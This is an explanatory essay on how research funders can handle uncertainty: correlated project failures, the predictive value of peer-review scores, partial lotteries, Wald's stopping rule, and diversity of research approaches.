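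Projects in the same field are rarely independent. Suppose a funder pays for 20 studies, each looking for a different disease that plastic particles might cause. All 20 assume that the particles pass from the gut into the blood. If the particles don't, every study will fail. In each row below, each study has a 10 per cent chance of success overall, so the funder would average two successes.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that each study succeeds if it is true | Chance that all 20 fail |
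|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 10% | 12% |
| 50% | 20% | 51% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the funder has in effect made one bet and paid for it 20 times. This doesn't matter if the funder cares only about the average number of successes. But a second success is often worth less than the first, as with two vaccines for the same disease, and a funder with no successes after ten years may lose its own backers.

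When studies share an assumption, the funder can test it before paying for them all. Suppose the 20 studies cost £10 million in total, and a £500,000 experiment could settle whether the particles reach the blood. In the bottom row, the funder would pay for the experiment and then have a 10 per cent chance of paying for the studies. Its expected cost would fall from £10 million to £1.5 million, with the same average number of successes. The main drawback is that the studies would start later.

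Projects can also fail together because the same person chose them. A funder that relies on one trusted specialist in each field gets distinctive choices, as Karnofsky wanted, but takes on that specialist's mistakes. Using different specialists in different fields limits how many projects those mistakes affect. Within a field, the funder could ask each applicant which single fact, if false, would make the project pointless, and count how many give the same answer.

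### Can reviewers pick the winners?

Backing long shots works better if somebody can tell the good ones from the bad. The best evidence on whether anyone can comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Its panels give each application a percentile score, with lower scores for better applications, and the NIH usually funds the best-scoring ones first until the money runs out.

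In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha published an analysis of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. A score about 10 points worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer papers and 14 per cent fewer patents. So reviewers' scores seemed to help predict a grant's results beyond what an applicant's CV could show.

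Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. The area under the ROC curve was 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the NIH had funded only half of these grants, chosen by score, a grant in the top half for citations would have had a 58 per cent chance of being funded, compared with 50 per cent in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations.

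The two studies differ partly because Li and Agha included grants with scores worse than 40, which are easier to tell from the best. They also measured the average difference between grants with better and worse scores, while Fang and colleagues measured how well scores sort individual grants. In Fang and colleagues' narrower group, a score 10 points worse still went with nearly 100 fewer citations, a large difference when half the grants had fewer than 128. But citations vary so much from grant to grant that scores are a poor guide to which of two grants will be cited more. Fang and colleagues add that part of the link may come from changes in citation habits over the years, which they did not adjust for.

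An agency that makes thousands of grants can therefore gain from following the scores, even though luck decides the result for each applicant near the cut-off.

It is less clear whether reviewers can recognise the rare hits. Li and Agha found that scores were more closely linked to papers in the top 0.1 per cent for citations than to citations in general. But *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants in which scores hardly separated those that led to a paper in the top tenth from those that didn't, with an area under the curve of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

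All of these studies looked only at applications that won funding, so they can't show how well reviewers turn away weak applications or, as with the horizon scans, how many important candidates were rejected.

There is a little evidence about applications that narrowly miss being funded. When the American government's economic stimulus gave the NIH's heart institute extra money, the institute funded 165 applications it would normally have turned down. Wang reports no statistically significant difference in citations per million dollars between these grants and 458 that had met the usual standard. The two groups may still have differed in quality, but by too little for the study to detect.

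### How much do reviewers agree?

If reviewers could recognise good applications, they should usually agree on them. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process and studied how 43 reviewers rated 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality, and an application's result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* explains that each reviewer consistently gave worse scores to applications in which they had found more weaknesses. But one reviewer might treat three weaknesses as minor while another treated them as fatal.

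Discussion led reviewers on the same panel to agree with one another, but different panels still reached different opinions. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), by the same team, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

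The narrow range of applications also affects these results. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee point out in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* that the 25 applications had all eventually won funding, so they were probably similar in quality. In their own data on 72 applications to another programme, the reliability of a single review was about 0.4 across the full range, but much lower and sometimes zero among the best applications. Reviewers can therefore agree fairly well on which applications are weak, but a funder that can fund only one in ten has to choose among the strong ones, where reviewers agree least.

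The newest and largest study is Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which began with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has:

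reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

At the Research Council of Norway, *r* was 0.23 and applications had about 3.5 reviews each, giving a reliability of about 0.5. Reaching 0.75, the usual standard for "good", would take 11 reviews per application there and 8 to 14 at the other funders. Training reviewers to be less harsh or less generous would barely help, because stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

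As with forecasts, averaging doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares, so eleven reviewers who all distrust an unfamiliar method will reject it very reliably.

### Does a lone enthusiast know something?

Some funders have tried to protect unusual ideas by giving each reviewer a *golden ticket*, the right to approve one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has done this since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Like hits-based giving, golden tickets are based on a distrust of consensus.

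Wang tested that reasoning on 10,625 papers that a large computer-science conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. He compared ways of choosing which of them to accept if the conference had taken 10 per cent more papers than it did. One rule chose the papers with the highest average scores. Another chose papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the average score. The papers with high averages later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 11 points. The papers chosen for one reviewer's enthusiasm did about as well as a random draw.

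This is the best evidence so far against the golden ticket, but it is indirect. The reviewers were scoring finished papers, and none of them had a golden ticket to use. A reviewer who can save only one proposal may choose more carefully than one who simply gives a high mark. The average percentile is also a poor measure of hits, since a paper that founds a new field scores barely higher than a merely popular one. Wang could verify later citations for only about 70 per cent of the eligible rejected papers.

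Discretion may work better when the person using it has more time and responsibility. At ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research, programme directors choose which proposals to fund. Wang reports that they favour proposals on which reviewers disagree, and that this has not significantly harmed projects' short-term performance. A funder that gives staff this freedom should ask for a forecast with each unusual choice, since disagreement alone is weak evidence that an idea is good.

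### Tolerating early failure

Funders can also influence how much risk scientists take once they have a grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, gives biologists wide freedom and tolerates early failure. NIH grants usually have shorter review cycles, and scientists whose first results disappoint may struggle to renew them.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The Institute's scientists produced roughly twice as many papers in the top 1 per cent for citations as the comparison group's record would have predicted. They also produced about a third more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

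The increase in poorly cited papers makes the result more convincing. If the Institute had just picked better scientists, we would expect fewer of these papers. Riskier research should produce more breakthroughs and more poorly cited papers, as happened here. The trade was probably a good one, because a breakthrough can change a field while a poorly cited paper wastes some time and money.

But nobody assigned the scientists to their funders at random, and statistical adjustment may have missed differences in talent or ambition. The Institute's scientists also had several advantages at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from that of freedom to change direction. And because the Institute chooses people who have already done excellent work, the same tolerance might have less effect on an average laboratory, where more of the failures would produce nothing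 useful.

### How a partial lottery works

If reviewers can't reliably rank the strong applications, a funder can use a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers screen out weak applications and chance decides only among those they can't separate. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major agency to use one.

The simplest lottery draws at random from every application above a minimum standard. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that have used it. One flaw, according to the paper, is that an application that only just passes can win while a clearly better one loses.

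A three-step version avoids this. Suppose a funder has 100 applications and enough money for 20.

1. Reviewers score every application, and the funder estimates how much each score might have changed with different reviewers.
2. It funds the 8 applications that would almost certainly have made the top 20 anyway, and rejects the 60 that almost certainly would not.
3. It draws lots among the other 32 for the remaining 12 grants, so each has a 37.5 per cent chance.

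The borderline group can be large. Wang describes an Australian study of 2,705 applications, of which 620 won funding. When researchers simulated different draws of reviewers, 59 per cent of the winners lost in some of the simulations. Only 9 per cent of all applications won every time.

*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* reports that funders' strongest motive is fairness, because an applicant's university, sex and race don't affect a draw. Some also want to shorten panel meetings, break deadlocks or fund a wider range of research.

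### What have the lotteries achieved?

There are still few evaluations. The Volkswagen Foundation ran a programme in which a jury chose some of the vetted proposals and a lottery chose others. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, published in October 2026, reports that the winners included more women and early-career researchers. Jury-selected and lottery-selected projects did not differ in publications or patent applications.

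This suggests that the jury's extra work did not improve the measured results. But publication counts could easily miss the jury's contribution if it lay in spotting one or two exceptional projects, which matter most in a programme meant to encourage daring research.

A German foundation that supports innovation in higher education went further by drawing lots before reviewing applications. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* examined three years of this scheme and found more women among applicants and winners, and a lower estimated total cost. The foundation did not randomly assign applicants to the old and new procedures, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

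Holding the lottery before applicants write full proposals can save a great deal of work. If 1,000 people would each spend ten days on a full proposal, asking them for a short outline and having only 200 lottery winners write the full version saves 8,000 days of proposal writing. But the draw also discards most of the best ideas. If 20 of the 1,000 were outstanding, only about 4 would survive on average, and reviewers could not recover the others. A lottery before review therefore suits programmes with many similar applications better than a search for a few exceptional ones.

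### The case against choosing by lot

The main objection to a lottery is that it ignores information from reviewers' scores. Figures from Fang and colleagues suggest that a funder choosing 50 of 100 sound applications would pick about 29 of the better half by score and 25 by lot. Four extra good projects are worth having, especially if the reviewers have already done the scoring. Wang found that choosing rejected papers by their average score also beat drawing them at random. But his lottery included every rejected paper, and a funder would normally draw only from a borderline group, where scores are less informative.

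A lottery also doesn't necessarily save reviewers time. In the three-step version, they still have to score every application. The proposal from Fang and colleagues would save more time, because reviewers would only identify the best fifth of applications and leave the rest of the selection to a lottery.

Reducing the role of peer review also carries political risks. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that it could damage public trust and frustrate researchers who want funders to reward merit. Applicants may object less than critics expect, though. Wang reports that people who applied to New Zealand's scheme favoured random selection by about two to one, and that scientists elsewhere tended to accept a lottery after peer review but not in place of it.

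A lottery also won't help unusual ideas much if reviewers screen them out before the draw. Wang cites a review of 105 studies which concluded that the clearest effect of grant peer review was a bias against innovative work. A funder that wants unusual ideas in the draw should ask only whether each study is ethical, feasible and able to answer its own question.

Under deep uncertainty, the best reason for a funder to use a lottery may be that it can learn from the applicants it turns down. The 12 winners and 20 losers in the three-step example should differ only by chance, so comparing them ten years later would help to show what the grants achieved. The funder would also learn how many rejected projects went on to matter. One round is too small to show much, and some losers will find money elsewhere, but several funders could pool their results if they agreed in advance on what to record.

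## When should a candidate be dropped, and what does humility require?

A funder should usually drop a candidate once the evidence against it passes a limit the funder set before the work began. Statisticians have a good rule for setting this limit, but it works only if someone knows how strongly each result counts for or against the candidate. Some ideas have recovered after looking hopeless for decades. To allow for this, a funder can write down what would lead it to reconsider a dropped candidate, and a research community can have a few people continue working on the idea after the rest have moved on.

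### Wald's stopping rule

Researchers usually decide before a test how many results to collect. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how a problem facing two American government analysts during the Second World War led the mathematician Abraham Wald to a different approach. In Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, researchers look at the evidence after every result and stop as soon as it is strong enough.

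The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a river compound harms fish and that it doesn't. After each result, the researchers multiply the likelihood ratios of all the results so far. They stop when the product passes an upper or a lower limit. If *f* is the false-positive rate they will accept and *m* is the share of important candidates they are willing to miss, the limits are approximately:

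upper limit = (1 − *m*) / *f*

lower limit = *m* / (1 − *f*)

Suppose a water agency testing a compound accepts 20 per cent false positives and 5 per cent misses. It stops testing once the results have multiplied the odds of harm by at least 4.75 (0.95/0.20) or by at most 0.0625 (0.05/0.80). Each laboratory test has a two-thirds chance of a positive result if the compound is harmful and a one-third chance if it is harmless, so a positive result doubles the odds of harm and a negative one halves them. Three positive results in a row multiply the odds by 8, which is above the upper limit, so the agency confirms the compound for further work. Four negative results in a row multiply them by 1/16, which equals the lower limit, so the agency drops it. When results are mixed, each positive cancels a negative, and the agency continues until positives lead by three or negatives lead by four.

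The limits are approximate because the odds move in jumps. In this example, the true rates are about 12 per cent for false positives and 5.5 per cent for misses. The agency needs about 8 results on average for a harmful compound and 9.5 for a harmless one. A plan with a fixed number of results would need 16 for every compound to achieve almost the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer results on average, whichever hypothesis is true. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* explains that the saving comes from easy cases, where a few results are enough to decide and the rest of a fixed sample would be wasted.

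A candidate that passes the upper limit may still be unlikely to matter. If 2 per cent of compounds are harmful, one that passes after three positive results has a 14 per cent chance of being harmful, and one that the agency drops has about a 1 in 800 chance.

An agency more worried about misses can lower the second limit, but it will then spend longer on harmless compounds. If it accepts a miss rate of only 1 per cent, negative results have to outnumber positive ones by seven before it drops a compound. A harmless compound then takes about 17 results on average.

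### When nobody knows what a result is worth

The rule looks decisive even when the results contain no information. If positive results were equally common for harmful and harmless compounds, the agency would still reach a verdict after 12 results on average, and would confirm 57 per cent of the compounds by chance.

Under deep uncertainty, researchers may know that a result supports a hypothesis without knowing how strongly. Suppose the agency's advisers agree only that a positive result multiplies the odds of harm by between 1.2 and 3, and that a negative one divides them by the same amount. Depending on the true figure, confirming a compound could take from 2 to 9 positive results in a row, and dropping it could take from 3 to 16 negative ones. The agency can still act when every figure in the range leads to the same decision. In other cases, it would do better to test its method on compounds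 whose effects it already knows than to collect more results it can't interpret.

The results of repeated checks also have to be independent, because three positive tests on one contaminated water sample may provide little more evidence than one.

The test is also hard to apply because "harmful" covers everything from slightly slower growth to mass death, and the chance of a positive result depends on the degree of harm. Schnuerch, who has extended Wald's test for use in psychology, notes that conventional tests with controlled error rates can compare only exact hypotheses and typically need assumptions about other unknown quantities. A funder can test for the smallest effect it would care about, but if neither hypothesis is close to the truth, the test will eventually favour the one that fits less badly.

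A funder should also set a maximum budget or a final date. Otherwise, a candidate with evenly mixed results could use up money for years.

### Can a struggling idea recover?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists couldn't use any rule of this kind to judge an idea instantly. In his 1970 account, scientists work within *research programmes*. Each has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of secondary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. A programme is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right, and *degenerating* if they only explain away failures. But a degenerating programme can become progressive again, so supporters aren't necessarily irrational to stay with it.

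One of his examples was the English chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5, and better measurements confirmed this. A century later, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37.

A chemist applying Wald's rule in 1850 would have dropped Prout's idea on the basis of accurate measurements. The likelihoods would have been wrong, because chemists assumed that a sample of pure chlorine contained only one kind of atom. More measurements of the same sort could not have revealed the error.

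The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that if scientists may reasonably wait for a degenerating programme to recover, they can always wait a little longer, so Lakatos's standards rule nothing out. Lakatos replied that people can stick with such a programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing, but that journals may reject their papers and research foundations may refuse to fund them.

That reply is convincing for a funder, who has to decide what to pay for next year, not whether an idea is false. Recoveries like Prout's are also a biased sample, since few people write about programmes that struggled and never recovered. If one dropped candidate in 50 would have recovered after 20 more years of funding, continuing all 50 for that long would take 1,000 years of funding for one recovery. That might occasionally be worth it, but the money would usually do more elsewhere.

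Keeping a record of why a candidate failed and what would justify trying again takes much less effort. For Prout's idea, the record might have read "reopen if anyone can separate a pure element into parts with different weights".

### Writing down reasons to stop

Once people have worked on a project for years, they can nearly always find a reason to continue. Stopping criteria written at the start make this harder, because others can compare the reason with them. For the river compound, the agency might write that it will stop if negative results outnumber positive ones by four, if it has spent £200,000, or if no second laboratory has reproduced the effect within three years. It can still change its mind, but it should have to explain what it has learned that it didn't expect.

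Some funders already do part of this. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, defines success in advance, asks how each grant could fail, and later compares the results with its expectations. It gives no figures on how often the comparison has changed a later decision.

Forecasts are more useful if people record their reasons as well as the probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave an 18 per cent chance that North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thought the regime had a 20 per cent chance of surviving but would almost certainly build a bomb if it did. The other thought it would almost certainly survive but probably wouldn't build one. Their forecasts would get the same score, although at least one of them badly misunderstood the country. If they had compared reasons, each might have corrected the other's mistake,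 and their combined forecast could have been as high as 81 per cent.

The scoring method matters too. If one reviewer gives a candidate a 1 per cent chance of mattering, another gives it 0.01 per cent, and it does matter, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.98 and almost exactly 1), even though the second reviewer's estimate was a hundred times lower. A *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be 4.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for forecasts of catastrophes because it heavily penalises dismissing something that then happens. For the same reason, it suits a funder whose main worry is dropping the wrong candidate.

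### Working with rivals

In 1890 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that people develop a parent's affection for their own theories and start looking for facts that support them. He recommended the *method of multiple working hypotheses*, in which a researcher lists every reasonable explanation at the start and investigates them together. He also noted that several explanations can be true at once. Rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust might each have helped form the basins of the Great Lakes, so geologists should ask how much each contributed.

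The method can prevent a mistake in Wald's test, which compares only two hypotheses at a time. Suppose damaged gills are three times as likely in fish exposed to the compound as in healthy fish. Damaged gills are then evidence that the compound is killing the fish, but a third hypothesis is that a parasite is killing them. If the parasite would damage gills just as often, the finding can't separate the two explanations, and the agency needs a different observation, such as whether fish upstream of the factory are dying too. But every extra hypothesis takes time to test, and Chamberlin accepted that the method could make people hesitant.

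A person who dislikes a hypothesis may not test it fairly, even if it is on the list. In an *adversarial collaboration*, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, researchers who disagree design a study together. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides should:

- explain each other's arguments well enough to satisfy the other side;
- agree in advance to limit the excuses they can make for unwelcome results;
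- state how likely each result is on their own view, and how far it would change their minds.

In one of their examples, sceptics about long-range forecasting see a 10 per cent chance that a study will find a large advantage for experts, while optimists see a 50 per cent chance. If the study finds one, the odds move towards the optimists by a factor of 5, and an onlooker who began undecided would end up 83 per cent confident that the optimists are right. If it doesn't, the odds move towards the sceptics by a factor of 1.8, and the same onlooker would end up 64 per cent confident that the sceptics are right.

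Tetlock and colleagues also propose that reviewers keep "Lakatosian scorecards", which record how forcefully each side dismisses awkward findings and how often it offers new, testable ideas. They admit that the scoring would be partly subjective, since reviewers could disagree about whether a new idea is creative or a fishing expedition.

These are proposals, and the closest evidence so far is discouraging. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. But the participants were debating forecasts that nobody could check for decades. Adversarial collaboration may work better where the two sides can agree on a study that will produce results soon, and it could help funders even if neither side concedes.

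### What a failed project teaches

Good Ventures acknowledges that a funder who expects most of its grants to fail may learn little from the failures. In the earlier example of 20 grants, if a grant has a 10 per cent chance of success under good judgement and a 2 per cent chance under poor judgement, a single failure is only 1.09 times as likely under poor judgement as under good. One success is as strong evidence of good judgement as about 19 failures are of poor judgement.

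If the funder's backers applied Wald's rule to the funder, with the same limits as the water agency, they would need 33 failures in a row to conclude that its judgement was poor. A success on the first grant would be enough to clear it. Neither is a practical basis for supervision when projects take ten years.

Shorter-term forecasts can help. Staff might predict that a laboratory has a 70 per cent chance of getting its method to work within a year, and a 40 per cent chance of having another team reproduce the results within three. Ten grants with three such forecasts each would give 30 outcomes to check long before anyone knew which grants had mattered. Checking them would show whether staff understand the projects, but not whether they chose important subjects.

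### Does humility belong to the person or the community?

Modest people can make a group worse at finding the truth. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes a game in which people take turns to draw three marbles from a bag and announce whether they think it contains more red or more blue. You draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, so your draw and theirs together are either evenly split or favour red. You sensibly say "red", and so does everyone after you. Nobody learns that you drew mostly blue, and the group can wrongly settle on red even if most of the marbles people drew were blue.

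Experiments have largely confirmed this for groups. The remedy is for people to report their own evidence before deferring to others. Funders can arrange this by collecting scores and reasons before the reviewers meet, as the conservation horizon scan does.

What people work on can matter as much as what they report. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a community may do better if some scientists pursue a method that they all consider less promising. In an invented example, ten teams are working on the same problem. Method A has a 60 per cent chance of being workable and method B a 30 per cent chance. If a method is workable, each team using it has a 30 per cent chance of success.

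| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 9 | 1 | 61% |
| 7 | 3 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 62% |

If every team independently chose the better method, all ten would choose A. Kitcher suggested that ambition could improve on this, because a scientist who joins a less crowded method shares the credit with fewer people. In the example, a team that cared only about credit would have a 5.8 per cent chance of getting it if all ten used A, and about 6.4 per cent if it alone switched to B. A second team would gain nothing by following. Ambition would therefore lead only one team to switch, while the best division has three teams on B. A funder could pay for the other two.

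On this view, a scientist can be stubborn without doing much harm, as long as others are working on the alternatives. But Zollman notes that people tend to explore unpopular options too little, because exploring them is a public good in which the explorer bears the burden and everyone shares the benefit. A funder that controls most of the money in a field also can't rely on others to correct its mistakes.

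### Can researchers share too much?

The history of stomach ulcers inspired Zollman's best-known work on this question, a 2010 model. In 1954 an American doctor reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from over 1,000 patients, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Zollman suggested that the field might have recovered sooner if fewer people had read the 1954 study or if more of its readers had been too stubborn to believe it.

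The model has two treatments with unknown success rates. Each researcher starts with random beliefs about them, uses whichever seems better, and learns from their own results and those of connected colleagues. A treatment that nobody uses produces no new evidence. If everyone sees all the results, one unlucky run can lead the whole group to abandon the better treatment for good. If the researchers form a ring, in which each sees only their own results and those of two neighbours, some of them will probably keep using it until the evidence improves.

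In Zollman's simulations, the ring was slower but more often found the better treatment. Giving researchers very strong initial beliefs also helped. Combining the two left groups still divided after 10,000 rounds, so he concluded that communities need diversity that lasts for a while and then ends.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is very hard. In Zollman's simulations, one treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the other 50.1 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about two million trials. Rosenstock and colleagues simulated groups of ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round. When the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points, and at 52.5 per cent or more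 it disappeared.

Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent, full communication led to the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time, after 20 rounds on average. The ring led to the right answer every time but took 1,977 rounds.

The advantage was greatest when there were few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the options. Unfortunately, early research on weak signals fits this description fairly well, so funders can't use the finding to dismiss the problem. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2016) used a different kind of model and also found that diversity helped only when problems were hard enough.

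Zollman cites several experiments in which groups of real people searching for a good solution sometimes did better with less information about each other's attempts. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes a field experiment in which 733 programmers competed to write an algorithm. Those who could see each other's unfinished code quickly converged on the most successful recent versions, while those who couldn't tried a much wider range of approaches. This supports the idea that sharing reduces variety, but variety is useful only if it eventually leads to a better solution.

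Hiding results seems a poor remedy even where the effect is real. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer that researchers keep testing both options or require more data before rejecting one. A funder could keep all results open and still pay one or two teams to continue with the unpopular method for a fixed period, with written criteria for stopping. After 1954, one such team using a different stain might have been enough.

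### Does cluelessness justify doing nothing?

A more radical reason for humility is that the long-run effects of any choice may be far larger than the ones we can foresee. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two versions of this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). In the simple version, helping someone across the road might change who meets whom, and so who exists in a hundred years. We have no more reason to expect a good result than a bad one, so these possibilities cancel out and we can ignore them.

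Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss because there are real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is charity that saves lives in poor countries, which may affect population size in ways that could be good or bad for later generations. People who study the question may be unable to settle on a single probability, and the evidence isn't balanced in a way that lets them assume the two sides cancel out.

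This doesn't support inaction, because refusing to fund something also has long-run effects, and a person who is clueless about the effects of funding it is equally clueless about the effects of refusing. If funding a cheap water filter could turn out anywhere from 90 units worse to 110 units better than not funding it, then not funding it could turn out anywhere from 110 units worse to 90 units better.

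Uncertainty about long-run effects supports further study only if the study could settle which option is better. Suppose a funder is considering a filter with a known benefit of 10 units. The filter also has an effect on migration of between −30 and +30, which researchers could measure, and other long-run effects of between −70 and +70 that they could not. Even the most encouraging result on migration would leave a total of between −30 and +110, so the funder still would not know whether funding the filter was better than not funding it. If the other effects were only between −20 and +20, the same result would leave a total of between +20 and +60, and the study could justify funding the filter. Studies can also have long-run effects, for example if someone uses the results to do harm.

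Cluelessness may also matter less when a funder is choosing between similar candidates. Two studies of river chemicals probably have much the same unknown effects on population or politics a century from now, so the funder can compare them on what it does know. The problem is much more serious when the choice is between river chemicals and, say, research on preventing wars. A funder facing that choice should admit that its decision rests partly on judgement, and should be less surprised than usual if other reasonable people choose differently.
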